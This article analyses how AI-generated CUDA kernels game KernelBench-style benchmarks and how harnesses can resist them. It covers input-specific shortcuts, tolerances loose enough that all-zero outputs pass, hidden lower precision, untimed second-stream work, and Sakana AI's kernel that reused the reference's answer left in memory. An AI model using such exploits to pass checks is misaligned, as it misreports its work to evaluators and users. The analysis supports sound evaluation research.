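Predictions that depend on the column would expose the mistake. For example, with targets +1 and −1 and a 2 × 2 prediction matrix whose rows are both (1, 0), the correct loss is 0.5, but the kernel returns 1. Real predictions should be related to their targets, so the kernel would be useless in training.

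The kernel ran 8.3 times as fast as the baseline, probably mostly because it never stored the huge intermediate matrix rather than because of the wrong index. A correct kernel could also avoid storing that matrix. Zhang and colleagues describe the code as exploiting the known input distribution, but it looks more like an ordinary indexing error that the test failed to catch.

The cumulative product task replaces each number in a row with the product of all the numbers up to that point. GPT-5.5's kernel fills the output with zeros, multiplies along each row, and stops once the running product is exactly zero. The test inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The natural logarithm of such a number averages −1, so the product of $n$ of them is typically around $e^{-n}$. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, or roughly $e^{-103}$, so the product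 underflows to zero after about 100 of the row's 32,768 numbers. The kernel skips the rest, which gives it a 4.3× speedup.

The kernel's output is correct as long as the numbers remaining after the product reaches zero are finite, because zero times any finite number is zero. If one of them were an infinity or a NaN, the reference would return NaN, while the kernel would leave a zero. A more ordinary input, with every number close to 1, would instead remove the speedup, because the product would never underflow and a single thread would have to work through the whole row. The hidden test doesn't detect this slowdown because it measures only correctness on the altered inputs.

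Zhang and colleagues write that the product underflows on all four versions of the inputs, but that can't be true for the version scaled by 3. The average logarithm of those inputs is $\ln 3 - 1$, or about 0.1, so the product grows until it overflows. Elsewhere, they list this version as one of the two they discarded because the reference gave invalid output.

Gemini 3 Flash's shortcut is in a Level 3 network called NetVLAD, which summarises image features as $K = 32$ vectors of 512 numbers each. The reference scales each vector to length 1, joins them into one long vector and scales that to length 1 as well. If all 32 vectors have length 1, the length of the joined vector is

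$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert v_k \rVert^2} = \sqrt{K} \approx 5.66$$

The kernel multiplies by $1/\sqrt{K}$ without measuring the length, for a speedup of 1.1×. This is valid unless one of the vectors is zero, which can happen if no feature belongs to its cluster. Scaling leaves a zero vector at zero, so the true length falls from $\sqrt{32}$ to $\sqrt{31}$ and the kernel's output is about 1.6% too small. The kernel might still pass the test on such an input, because a typical number in the output is about 0.008, so the error would be about 0.0001, and the tolerance is 0.001.

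The last of the four shortcuts barely affects the score. A Level 3 task runs an LSTM, a network that carries a hidden state from one step of a sequence to the next. The task sets the initial state to random numbers, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 set it to zeros and gained 2%. After 512 steps, the initial state has almost no influence on the output. A short sequence would reveal the difference, although even a faithful kernel would not exactly match the reference if it drew different random numbers.

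The count of four is probably too low. Eight other kernels simplified transposed convolutions incorrectly but stayed within the tolerance on every version of the inputs. Only one of the two reviewing models flagged them.

### Should the shapes change as well?

Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes fixed because fast CUDA code often depends on them. Their example is Level 2 task 92, in which a convolution produces 64 channels. GPT-5.5 fused the operations that follow the convolution into a loop with a fixed limit of 64 iterations, and its kernel was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Because the limit is set at compile time, the compiler can unroll the loop, writing out every step, and keep the intermediate values in registers, the fastest storage on the chip. If the limit were set only at run time, the compiler couldn't unroll the loop this way and might have to move values to slower memory.

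With more than 64 channels, however, this kernel would ignore the extra ones and return a wrong answer without warning. A second GPT-5.5 kernel, for a vision transformer in Level 3, adds up at most 128 terms in each dot product. That is enough for the test, but the reference's default size is 512. Both reviewing models classified these two kernels as hacks. Zhang and colleagues overruled them, arguing that the kernels are correct for the stated task and that a human CUDA engineer would do the same.

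A careful engineer would also check the shape and send anything unexpected to a general kernel, as GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel does. A shape check is therefore not in itself evidence of cheating, but the specialised branch must compute the right function for every value it may receive.

Most of the evidence for varying the input shapes comes from production systems. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 30 operators from records of Alibaba's deployed models and found enough variety to include 440 shapes, nearly 15 per operator. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels with good benchmark scores routinely slow down or fail in real serving systems, partly because the benchmarks use synthetic inputs and simplified interfaces.

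Some bugs appear only at certain input sizes. A GPU kernel usually processes a row in blocks, and if the row doesn't fill its last block, the kernel has to pad it. A softmax kernel should pad with −∞, because $e^{-\infty} = 0$ adds nothing to the sum. If it pads with 0 instead, each padded position adds $e^0 = 1$. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, every output should be 1/3, but the faulty kernel returns 1/4.

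*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tested a kernel with this bug. The kernel passed all ten cases with regular sizes, such as rows of 256 numbers, but failed six of ten cases with sizes chosen to leave a block partly empty. With a random mixture of sizes, it failed 13 of 30. Sarkar wrote the bug on purpose, so the experiment shows that fixed-shape tests can miss such errors, but not how often language models make them.

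A kernel can also stay correct on a new shape but lose its speed. Lange and colleagues timed kernels on shapes their search had not used. The kernels for layer normalisation and for a small linear layer with ReLU became less effective, while the kernel for a block of the image network ResNet kept its advantage.

These positions are easier to reconcile if each task states which shapes a kernel must support, as *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) recommends for production kernels. Evaluators could then check correctness on all of those shapes without penalising a kernel for failing on others. A model could still write specialised code for the most common shape, provided its kernel also handled the other stated shapes.

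### The 31% estimate

The number of kernels that count as correct depends heavily on what the tests vary. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, estimated that KernelBench overstated the correctness of generated kernels by 31 percentage points. They sampled three generated kernels for each Level 1 task and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write tests to expose them. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on all the kernels in Sakana AI's collection.

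This is strong evidence that the standard test was too narrow, since each new test targeted a flaw in real generated code. It doesn't contradict KernelBench's comparison of five random inputs with 100, because that comparison never varied the input shape or the input generator.

However, Zhu and colleagues also count failures caused by different array shapes, memory layouts and hardware, so the 31 points don't measure how many kernels failed at the task as written. A memory layout is the order in which an array's numbers are stored. A transposed array, for example, may keep its original order in memory, so a kernel that expects each row's numbers to be stored side by side will read the wrong ones. KernelBench doesn't require kernels to handle such inputs, and Zhang and colleagues would accept some of the kernels that fail on them. The kernels also came from a single project's search, so another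 set of models could give a quite different figure.

The one example that Zhu and colleagues print is less convincing than the total, because it isn't clear that the printed code has the fault they describe. They say a layer normalisation kernel reads uninitialised memory when it has more threads than numbers to normalise. But in the printed code, every thread first stores its partial sum, which is zero if it had nothing to add.

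### Hiding the test inputs from the model

A model can tailor its code to the test data because the prompt includes `get_inputs`. To try to prevent this, Zhang and colleagues removed the input functions and every test setting, including the exact dimensions, from the prompts for the four tasks whose shortcuts had survived. They kept only the reference class and a note on what each dimension meant, such as batch size or sequence length.

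None of the new kernels contained the old shortcut. The hinge loss kernel matched targets to columns, the cumulative product kernel processed the whole row, and the NetVLAD kernel measured the vector's length. This is weak evidence that hiding the inputs caused the change, because Zhang and colleagues don't report generating new kernels with the original prompt for comparison. Another attempt with that prompt might have removed the indexing error anyway.

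Someone also has to write the notes on dimensions by hand for each task, which is why Zhang and colleagues did not apply the method to the whole benchmark. The larger drawback may be slower kernels, because a model that isn't told there are 64 channels can't write a loop for exactly 64. Zhang and colleagues don't report how fast the new kernels were.

For some models, that drawback may be small. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) asked two open models to write CUDA kernels for three operations, each at ten sizes. The models chose much the same block sizes and other settings whatever the input size, even when the prompt told them to pay attention to it. For matrix multiplication, three values covered up to 78% of the kernels. These choices made some kernels up to 1.76 times slower than the best settings would have. But both versions of the prompt included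 the sizes, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a model isn't given them. GPT-5.5's 64-channel loop also shows that a stronger model can make good use of the sizes.

A compromise would be to give the model the exact shapes but not the distribution of the values. That would still allow the 64-channel loop, but code that returned the ReLU input unchanged would rely on a guess that no value was negative. On KernelBench, the model might not have to guess, because the input functions are public and could be in its training data. Newer benchmarks can keep some cases private from the start. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for neural processing units, includes hidden cases so that a kernel can't pass by storing the answers to the public ones. It also lets evaluators refresh the inputs.

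## Numerical tolerances that accept wrong answers

A correct kernel rarely returns exactly the same numbers as the reference, so a harness has to accept small differences. KernelBench applies the same limit on these differences to every task at a given precision. On a few tasks, all the correct outputs are smaller than this limit, so a kernel that returns only zeros can pass.

### Why correct outputs differ

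Most additions of 32-bit floating-point numbers involve some rounding, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Just above 16,777,216, for example, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218.

A fast GPU kernel splits a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums. Two correct kernels may split the sum differently, and adding the numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Wang, Ni and colleagues note in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (2026) that requiring exact equality would reject these valid changes of order.

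KernelBench therefore compares outputs with a PyTorch function called allclose. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.allclose*, two arrays $x$ and $y$ match if every pair of elements satisfies

$$|x_i - y_i| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol} \cdot |y_i|$$

where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol is the relative tolerance. The two terms on the right are equal when $|y_i| = \text{atol}/\text{rtol}$. KernelBench gives both tolerances the same value, so the absolute term is the larger one for every output below 1. For an output of 1,000 it hardly matters, but for an output of 0.001 it makes up almost the whole allowance.

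The original harness set both atol and rtol to 0.01. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) quotes newer code that uses 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for the common 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. This code passes the reference output to allclose as $x$ and the new kernel's output as $y$. If the kernel returns all zeros, the relative term is zero, so the output passes whenever no correct value is larger than atol in absolute value.

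A 16-bit format needs a loose relative tolerance. BF16 holds only eight significant binary digits, so rounding alone can change a number by about 0.4%. Rounding doesn't justify a loose absolute tolerance, because the error shrinks along with the number. Compared with KernelBench, PyTorch's own testing function has a looser default relative tolerance for BF16 (0.016) but an absolute tolerance a thousand times tighter (0.00001).

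### Two softmax kernels that skipped the work

Agarwal and colleagues tested models on the first 60 Level 1 tasks in BF16. Task 23 applies softmax to 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers each. Every row of the correct output adds up to 1, so the average output is

$$\frac{1}{393{,}216} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-6}$$

The tolerance of 0.01 is about 4,000 times as large. Two generated kernels passed this task without computing a softmax over the row.

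The first kernel split each row into 384 chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each chunk separately. Each chunk therefore added up to 1, and the whole row added up to 384 instead of 1. The typical output was about 0.001, which is 384 times too large but well within 0.01 of the right answer. The kernel had a speedup of 1.741×, and Agarwal and colleagues treated it as their best result for two days.

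The second kernel got a 283× speedup and wrote only 0.3% of its output. Each row added up to 0.0026. Both figures match one chunk of 1,024 numbers out of 393,216, so the kernel probably wrote one chunk per row, with values of about the right size, and left the rest untouched. The researchers investigated only because no kernel could move that much data so quickly.

KernelBench also has a checker that scans the source code for forbidden library calls. It did not flag either kernel, because neither called a library. Both kernels came from ordinary sampling, with no search or training that rewarded speed.

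An array of zeros would pass on four of the 60 tasks:

| Level 1 task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass at 0.0001 (32-bit) | Zeros pass at 0.01 (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, softmax | 0.00000402 | yes | yes |
| 37, Frobenius norm | 0.0000398 | yes | yes |
| 53, minimum | 0.0036 | no | yes |
| 39, L2 norm | 0.0068 | no | yes |

The outputs are tiny because the arrays are large. Task 37 divides each number in the array by the square root of the sum of all the numbers' squares, and task 39 does the same within each row. For $n$ numbers of similar size, each output is around $1/\sqrt{n}$. Task 53 returns the smallest of many random numbers between 0 and 1, which is usually close to 0.

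METR's filter for outputs between −0.01 and 0.01 would have removed all four tasks. In KernelBench v0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab aimed to keep Level 2 outputs within the range that the tolerances assume. But it also enlarged many arrays so that kernels would run for at least a millisecond. For softmax and the two norms, longer rows or larger arrays produce smaller outputs, so enlarging them probably made the problem worse.

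Agarwal and colleagues nearly made the same mistake in DLRM-Bench, their own set of 12 tasks from recommendation systems. In the first draft, the largest output of one task was 0.0125, or 1.25 times the tolerance. After they rescaled the starting values, the largest output of every task was at least 38.9 times the tolerance. An evaluator can compare the reference's largest output with the tolerance before any model writes a kernel.

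The start-up Wafer describes a similar case on an AMD chip. An agent's kernel requested 256 bytes more fast memory than the chip has, then read and wrote memory it had never initialised. Its softmax output was garbage but still passed allclose at a tolerance of 0.001.

### Why rescaled inputs do not expose the zeros

The hidden test in KernelBench-Verified runs each kernel on the original inputs and three rescaled versions, with a tolerance of 0.001. Zhang and colleagues don't report trying an array of zeros, but the result follows from the softmax formula.

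Suppose each of the $n$ inputs in a row is a random number between 0 and 1 multiplied by a factor $c$. The average of $e^{cx}$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 is $(e^c - 1)/c$, so the denominator of the softmax is close to $n$ times that. The largest possible output is then about

$$\frac{\max(1, e^c)}{n\,(e^c - 1)/c}$$

With $n = 393{,}216$, the four versions give these values:

| Version | Factor $c$ | Largest correct output |
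|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.0000040 |
| Scaled up | 3 | 0.0000080 |
| Scaled down | 0.01 | 0.0000026 |
| Negated | −1 | 0.0000040 |

The first value agrees with the maximum that Agarwal and colleagues measured. Even the largest value is 1/125 of the tolerance, so an array of zeros passes all four versions. It would also pass with a tolerance of 0.00001, the setting in robust-kbench and the default absolute tolerance in PyTorch's testing function.

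The Frobenius norm task has the same weakness. Multiplying every input by 3 also multiplies the norm by 3, so the outputs don't change, and negating the inputs changes only the outputs' signs. The largest output stays near 0.00004 in every version, 1/25 of the tolerance, so returning all zeros would still pass. Zeros would fail on the other two exposed tasks, whose largest outputs exceed 0.001 on the original inputs.

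Zhang and colleagues' language-model reviewers would probably detect a kernel that only writes zeros. *SOL-ExecBench* rejects such a kernel automatically, unless the reference also returns zeros. The 283× kernel would still pass this check because 0.3% of its output was not zero.

### When a stricter tolerance misleads

Lowering the tolerance seems like the obvious remedy, but it can reject valid kernels and distort the score. Zhang and colleagues graded the same kernels at 0.001 and at 0.0001. Level 1 changed the most:

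| Model | Correct at 0.001 | Mean speedup | Correct at 0.0001 | Mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 0.90× | 83% | 1.25× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.85× | 83% | 0.85× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 0.46× | 71% | 0.85× |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 0.32× | 72% | 0.64× |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 0.29× | 73% | 0.57× |

With the stricter tolerance, GPT-5.5's kernels went from slower than PyTorch on average to 25% faster, although none of them had changed. The average rose because it covers only correct kernels, and the ones that failed were mostly slow. If the other 83 kernels stayed the same, the 16 that dropped out must have had a geometric mean speedup of about 0.16×, meaning they took about six times as long as PyTorch.

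Zhang and colleagues argue that most of these slow kernels were valid. Many add up long rows of numbers, as in layer normalisation or softmax. They use a standard error estimate to argue that rounding alone can bring the error in such a sum close to the stricter limit.

Let $s_k$ be the running total after $k$ additions, and let $\delta_k$ be the relative rounding error of addition $k$. This error is never larger than the unit roundoff $u$, which is $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers. The error in the final sum is approximately

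$$E \approx \sum_{k=1}^{N} \delta_k s_k$$

If every $\delta_k$ had the same sign, the error would grow in proportion to $N$. In practice the signs vary and the errors partly cancel, as the steps of a random walk do. For positive numbers of similar size, $s_k$ is about $k/N$ of the final sum $s_N$, so the typical relative error is at most about

$$\frac{|E|}{|s_N|} \approx u\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^2} \approx u\sqrt{\frac{N}{3}}$$

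The error therefore grows with $\sqrt{N}$. Zhang and colleagues leave out the factor of 3 and put the error for a million numbers at about 0.00012, just above the stricter tolerance. But they give $2^{-24}$ as $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$, which is $2^{-23}$. The correct value, $5.96 \times 10^{-8}$, halves their estimate to 0.00006, which is below the tolerance.

They then multiply their estimate by about five, to a total error of up to 0.0006, to allow for several sums in a row and for functions such as the exponential. They don't derive this factor. Multiplying the corrected figure by five gives 0.0003, so a valid kernel could still fail at a tolerance of 0.0001, but the case is weaker than they present it.

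The estimate also assumes that a single thread adds a long run of numbers. A kernel can instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. With a million numbers, each goes through only about 20 additions, so the error is far smaller. Some of the kernels that failed at 0.0001 may therefore have been less accurate than they needed to be. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost no tasks at the stricter setting, either because its sums were more accurate or because it had already failed the affected tasks.

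A stricter tolerance would also miss some real mistakes. The hinge loss kernel that matches targets to rows instead of columns has a typical error of about 0.00001, so it would usually pass under either tolerance.

### Measuring errors against the size of the output

Agarwal and colleagues replaced allclose with checks that don't depend on the scale of the output. One is the relative Frobenius error. If $y$ is the correct output and $\hat{y}$ is the kernel's, it is

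$$\frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert_F}{\lVert y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert y \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the elements. An array of zeros has an error of exactly 1, or 100%, however small the correct outputs are. Agarwal and colleagues accept errors below 2%.

This check on relative Frobenius error can miss a serious error in a small part of a large array. If a softmax kernel fills one of its 4,096 rows with zeros and gets the others right, the relative error is about $\sqrt{1/4096}$, or 1.6%, and the kernel passes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also divide the largest single error by the largest correct output and require the result to be below 5%. The zeroed row has an error of 100% on this measure, so the kernel fails. But if one correct output is 100 and all the others are below 5, a kernel could return zero for all the others and still pass this second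 check.

Dividing each error by its own correct value makes ordinary rounding errors look huge when that value is close to zero. When Agarwal and colleagues divided by the correct value or by $10^{-12}$, whichever was larger, three correct convolution kernels appeared to be wrong by a factor of $10^{11}$.

They also compare the share of the output that a kernel wrote with the share that is nonzero in the reference, because some correct kernels leave zeros in place. Their kernel for multiplying upper triangular matrices wrote 50.01% of its output, which was correct because the rest of the product is zero.

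Another check uses invariants, properties that every correct output has. Softmax rows add up to 1, and a row divided by its L2 norm has length 1. The chunked softmax kernel failed this check by a factor of 384.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, any one of these kinds of check detects both faulty softmax kernels. But checking the share of output written can't detect the chunked kernel, which must have filled all 384 chunks for its rows to add up to 384. Checking an invariant such as the row sums can also miss faults. A kernel that wrote 1/393,216 everywhere would fill its whole output and have perfect row sums without reading any input. For inputs between 0 and 1, its relative Frobenius error would be about 28%, so the first check would catch it.

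These checks work only if the reference and the kernel have the same weights. Both sides usually create their own random starting weights, so the harness has to reset the random seed before it builds each one. When Agarwal and colleagues forgot to do this, three correct convolution kernels showed errors of about 140%. Two unrelated outputs of the same magnitude would give roughly that error, because their difference is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as either one.

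### A 64-bit reference and calibrated tolerances

A reference computed in 32-bit arithmetic has its own rounding errors, so a difference between its output and the kernel's could come from either one. *The Correctness Illusion* avoids this by computing the reference on the CPU with 64-bit numbers, then rounding the result to the kernel's precision. The unit roundoff for 64-bit numbers is about $10^{-16}$, so even a sum of a million numbers is accurate to about 13 digits.

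Sarkar combined this reference with fuzzing, which tests a program on many automatically generated inputs. A short description of each operation specifies which dimensions must match. In matrix multiplication, for example, the width of the first matrix must equal the height of the second. The fuzzer then picks sizes from a list that deliberately includes awkward ones, such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025. Each operation and number format has its own absolute tolerance, with no relative term.

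The first collection had 24 kernels, nine of which contained a bug. Some were written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming, and others were CPU stand-ins. Sarkar ran 30 cases for each kernel in each of two number formats. The test flagged all nine faulty kernels and passed the other 15. A second collection added a correct and a faulty version of FlashAttention, and the test classified all 26 kernels correctly on each of five GPU models, from the RTX 3060 to the H100.

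Sarkar planted all ten bugs, including the softmax padding error. Another of the bugs shows how a standard test can miss an error. RMSNorm divides each number in a row by the square root of the row's mean square, but the faulty kernel divides by the mean square itself. If the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the mean square and its square root are both close to 1, so the correct and faulty kernels return almost the same numbers. With inputs three times as large, the faulty kernel's outputs are about a third of the correct values.

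Another example, a faulty GELU kernel that omits a factor of ½ and so returns twice the correct value, is less convincing. Sarkar reports that it passed a standard test on one shape. With a tolerance of 0.01, a doubled output passes only if the correct value is no more than about 0.01 in magnitude, and most GELU outputs on ordinary random inputs are larger. The test it passed was therefore probably weaker than KernelBench's.

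A 64-bit reference gives the right answer but does not determine how much error to allow. In a companion paper, *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026), Sarkar sets this limit from the errors of correct kernels. For each operation and number format, the method records the largest error in each test case, takes the 95th percentile of these errors, and multiplies it by 1.5. The new limits were 7 times tighter than the old ones for 32-bit layer normalisation and 2,184 times tighter for 16-bit attention.

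With these limits, the test flagged 2,034 of 2,467 runs of faulty kernels (82.4%), up from 1,805 with the old limits. Detection improved most for softmax kernels that pad a partly filled block incorrectly. Flagging every faulty run would be difficult because some bugs have no effect at some sizes. The test also wrongly flagged 20 of 1,882 runs of correct kernels, up from none.

Sarkar calibrated the limits on one kernel per operation and one GPU model. Another valid algorithm might round differently and fail, which is a drawback for a benchmark meant to encourage new algorithms. The limits also depend on the array sizes used for calibration. The calibrated limit for 16-bit softmax is 0.0000229, but the correct values in KernelBench's rows of 393,216 numbers average about 0.0000025, so an array of zeros would still pass.

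*SOL-ExecBench* calibrates its tolerances separately for each set of array sizes. For its BF16 and 32-bit problems, NVIDIA's researchers run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, find the absolute tolerance it needs, and add a 25% margin. Each set of sizes also has its own relative tolerance and a minimum share of elements that must match.

### Speed from lower precision

A loose tolerance also lets a kernel gain speed by using lower precision than the task specifies. A kernel for a 32-bit task can convert its inputs to FP16 or BF16, do the calculation, and convert the result back. This halves the data it moves for each number, and Tensor Cores, the parts of an NVIDIA GPU built for matrix multiplication, process 16-bit numbers quickly.

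*CuTeGen* (2026), which describes a system for generating kernels, compares its results with those of a rival system, CudaForge. For 24% of the tasks on which CudaForge reported a speedup, its best kernel used lower precision. Many of these kernels rounded the inputs to 16 bits but summed the products in 32 bits, and many kernels of this kind pass KernelBench's test.

The benchmark's positive inputs help explain why. In the matrix multiplication where each output is a sum of 131,072 products, if all inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average product is ¼ and each output is about 32,768. Rounding an input to FP16 changes it by at most 0.05%, and these errors go in both directions and largely cancel. The error in the sum is typically about 0.035, whereas a relative tolerance of 0.0001 allows an error of about 3.3.

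With normally distributed inputs, the products have mixed signs and largely cancel too. A typical output is only about 360, and some are close to zero, while the typical error rises to about 0.1. For an output near zero, that error would fail even the original tolerance of 0.01. If the original inputs are all positive, the four versions of the inputs in KernelBench-Verified would not reveal the lower precision, because each version multiplies every input by the same factor, which keeps all the products positive.

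Lower precision can be a legitimate optimisation. PyTorch recommends TF32 for matrix multiplication in networks that don't need full 32-bit precision, and TF32 keeps no more significant digits than FP16. *SOL-ExecBench* lists downgraded precision among its reward hacks, but permits it if the input and output formats match the task's and the result meets a tight tolerance. This rule is sensible because a kernel's users care more about the accuracy of the result than the format of the intermediate steps. A benchmark should still state the precision it expects, because otherwise a speedup may come from comparing a 16-bit kernel with a 32-bit baseline.

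### What accepted errors do to a real model

The choice of tolerance depends on how much error a neural network can absorb. Wang and colleagues collected 1,160 published kernels that pass KernelBench's test and put them into 13 working models, replacing one type of operation at a time. Of 2,739 replacements, 55% changed at least one of the model's final answers. Most of these changed very few answers, and in 94.7% of cases accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point.

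Eleven replacements lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. The worst reduced the score of Gemma-4-E4B, a Google language model, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU from 67.0% to 5.5%.

These collapses don't prove that the tolerance was too loose. In two of them, the kernel produced infinities or NaNs on 840 of 1,000 questions, and any tolerance would have rejected those values if the test inputs had triggered them. Two other kernels each lowered the image model ConvNeXT's score by about 52 points, and the drop was almost the same in 32-bit, FP16 and BF16 arithmetic. Rounding errors would have differed greatly between those formats, so a bug that appears only on certain inputs or sizes is a more likely cause.

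In a second, more direct test of the effect of small errors, Wang and colleagues kept the original kernels but added random errors of up to 0.01 to their outputs, about as much as the 16-bit tolerance allows for small values. In Gemma-4-12B, such errors in one normalisation layer changed 73.6% of the answers on MMLU and lowered accuracy by 47 points. Errors of the same size in the final layer, which scores the possible next words, changed no answers.

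The experiment added independent random errors, but the errors in real kernels often follow a pattern, so the exact percentages may not apply to them. Still, the contrast between the two layers is strong evidence against using one tolerance for every operation. An error of 0.01 can be harmless in one part of a network and ruinous in another, and testing a kernel on its own doesn't show where it will be used.

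## Work that the timer does not count

A kernel can pass the correctness check and still show a false speedup, because GPU work is easy to time wrongly. Some kernels do their work where the timer doesn't count it. Others return an answer that the reference implementation left in memory, and so do almost no work. A harness can also mistime a legitimate kernel, especially one that runs for only a few microseconds.

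### How a harness times a GPU

When Python code running on the CPU calls a GPU operation, the CPU launches a kernel by adding it to the GPU's queue, then moves on without waiting for the result. Natalie Serrino warned in a talk at the AI Engineer Code 2025 conference that because these launches are asynchronous, a timer on the CPU can stop before the GPU has finished. If a launch takes 5 microseconds and the kernel takes 2 milliseconds, a timer that stops straight after the launch reports a time 400 times too short.

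A harness can avoid this by synchronising, which makes the CPU wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. It can also use CUDA events, markers that the CPU adds to the queue before and after the kernel. The GPU records when it reaches each marker. KernelBench uses events, and *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, a guide from the AI software project Jan, recommends them because they measure time on the GPU.

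The same guide shows why warm-up runs are necessary. In its example, the first call to a matrix multiplication took 2,775.5 microseconds and the second took 22.4, because the first call also loaded NVIDIA's library of matrix kernels. If a harness timed the baseline on its first call and the new kernel after a warm-up, the new kernel would appear 124 times as fast even if the two were equally fast.

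The evaluator also has to decide which steps to time. MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance* points out that one Python call may launch several kernels, copy memory or wait for earlier work, so timing needs to start and stop at the same points in every implementation. For example, a submission could rearrange a network's weights while building the network, before timing starts. That is sensible if the weights never change, but the comparison is unfair if the baseline has to rearrange them on every call.

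### Answers left in memory

When a program frees an array, PyTorch usually keeps the block of memory, with its contents, and reuses it for a later array of similar size. A kernel normally allocates memory for its output without clearing it, since the kernel will overwrite every value. If the kernel then writes nothing, the output contains whatever was in that memory before.

In many harnesses, the reference has just run on the same inputs, so those leftover values may be the right answer. In that case, the correctness check compares the reference's answer with a copy of itself. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists this as a common form of reward hacking on KernelBench. METR found its one suspected case only by inspecting solutions by hand.

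A model can accidentally produce a kernel that leaves old values in place, because the kernel fails to start or writes only part of its output. Such a kernel is very fast, so a search that keeps the fastest passing kernels will tend to select it.

### Sakana AI's 150× kernel

The best-known case came from Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search for fast kernels announced in February 2025. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim of "speedups as high as 10—100x" over both native and compiled PyTorch kernels. On its project page, Sakana AI advertised speedups of 381× for instance normalisation and 147× for multiplying two lower triangular matrices.

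Sakana AI already knew that its system could cheat. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that the company had thrown out some early results after finding that the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

Soon after the announcement, main_horse, a user of the social network X, tested a kernel with an advertised speedup of about 150× and found it roughly three times slower than PyTorch. The user then changed the order of execution and found that the kernel's output matched the reference only when PyTorch ran first. A kernel that computes its own answer should pass in either order, so this one was apparently reading PyTorch's result from memory.

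The kernel was probably the 147× triangular multiplication. Skipping the multiplications by zero reduces the arithmetic in that task only by a factor of about six, which is too little to explain the speedup. The reference code may have made the mistake easier to make. It multiplies the matrices and then copies the lower triangle of the product into a new array. The product is already zero above the diagonal, so the temporary array that holds it contains the complete answer. PyTorch frees that array as soon as the copy exists, and the next array of that size, which could be the new kernel's output, may get the same block of memory.

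Sakana AI confirmed the problem within days. In the statement that Halfacree reproduces, the company said its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code which let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". It also reported other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, apologised, and promised to revise the paper and results. An amended version of the paper credits main_horse with helping to identify the exploit and says it affected "a small percentage of cases". The company wrote that it had since made the harness more robust.

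The exploit distorted the headline figures more than the typical result. The amended paper reports a median speedup of 1.34× over all 250 tasks, and a median hardly changes if a small percentage of kernels are false. Its abstract still highlights speedups of at least 50× for fused 3D convolutions and for diagonal matrix multiplication, the task with the wasteful reference. According to Techmeme's (2025) summary of a Nikkei Asia report, Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which presumably means speedups of 1.1× to 2×.

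Lange and colleagues published the longer revision, robust-kbench, in September 2025. They used newer models and ran a new search, so their figures don't show how many of the February kernels were false. On the new benchmark, the forward-pass kernels reached speedups of up to 2.5×, much closer to Ha's estimate than to the original claim.

The February kernels are still in use. Sakana AI released an archive of 30,615 kernels, of which its harness had marked 17,481 as correct. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* compares its own agents with this archive on 59 tasks. For each task, it took the fastest kernel marked correct, rejected it if a review found gaming or only PyTorch calls, and moved on to the next fastest. It used Sakana's reported speedups and did not rerun the kernels, so a timing error that left no trace in the source code would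 have carried over into the comparison.

### Keeping the reference's answer away from the kernel

The simplest defence is to run the new kernel before the reference, so that the answer doesn't exist yet. Each test also needs new inputs, because the answer from an earlier test may still be in memory.

The harness can also fill the free memory with NaNs before the kernel runs, so that any value the kernel fails to write is obviously wrong. Another safeguard is to run the reference in a separate process, whose memory the new kernel can't reuse. The harness should do both before it starts the clock, since filling a large array takes time.

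Changing the order can introduce a smaller timing error. Serrino also warned in a talk at AI Engineer that the second program to run may benefit from data that the first left in the GPU's cache. If the new kernel always runs first, the reference gets that advantage. A harness can run the new kernel first to check correctness, then warm up both programs separately before timing them.

### Work on a second stream

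CUDA calls each of the GPU's queues a stream. Kernels in one stream run in order, but those in different streams can run at the same time. An event marks a point in only one stream. If a submission starts its real work on a second stream and doesn't make the first stream wait, the GPU reaches the closing event almost immediately. The work can still finish before the harness reads the output, so the kernel passes the correctness check with a time that is far too short.

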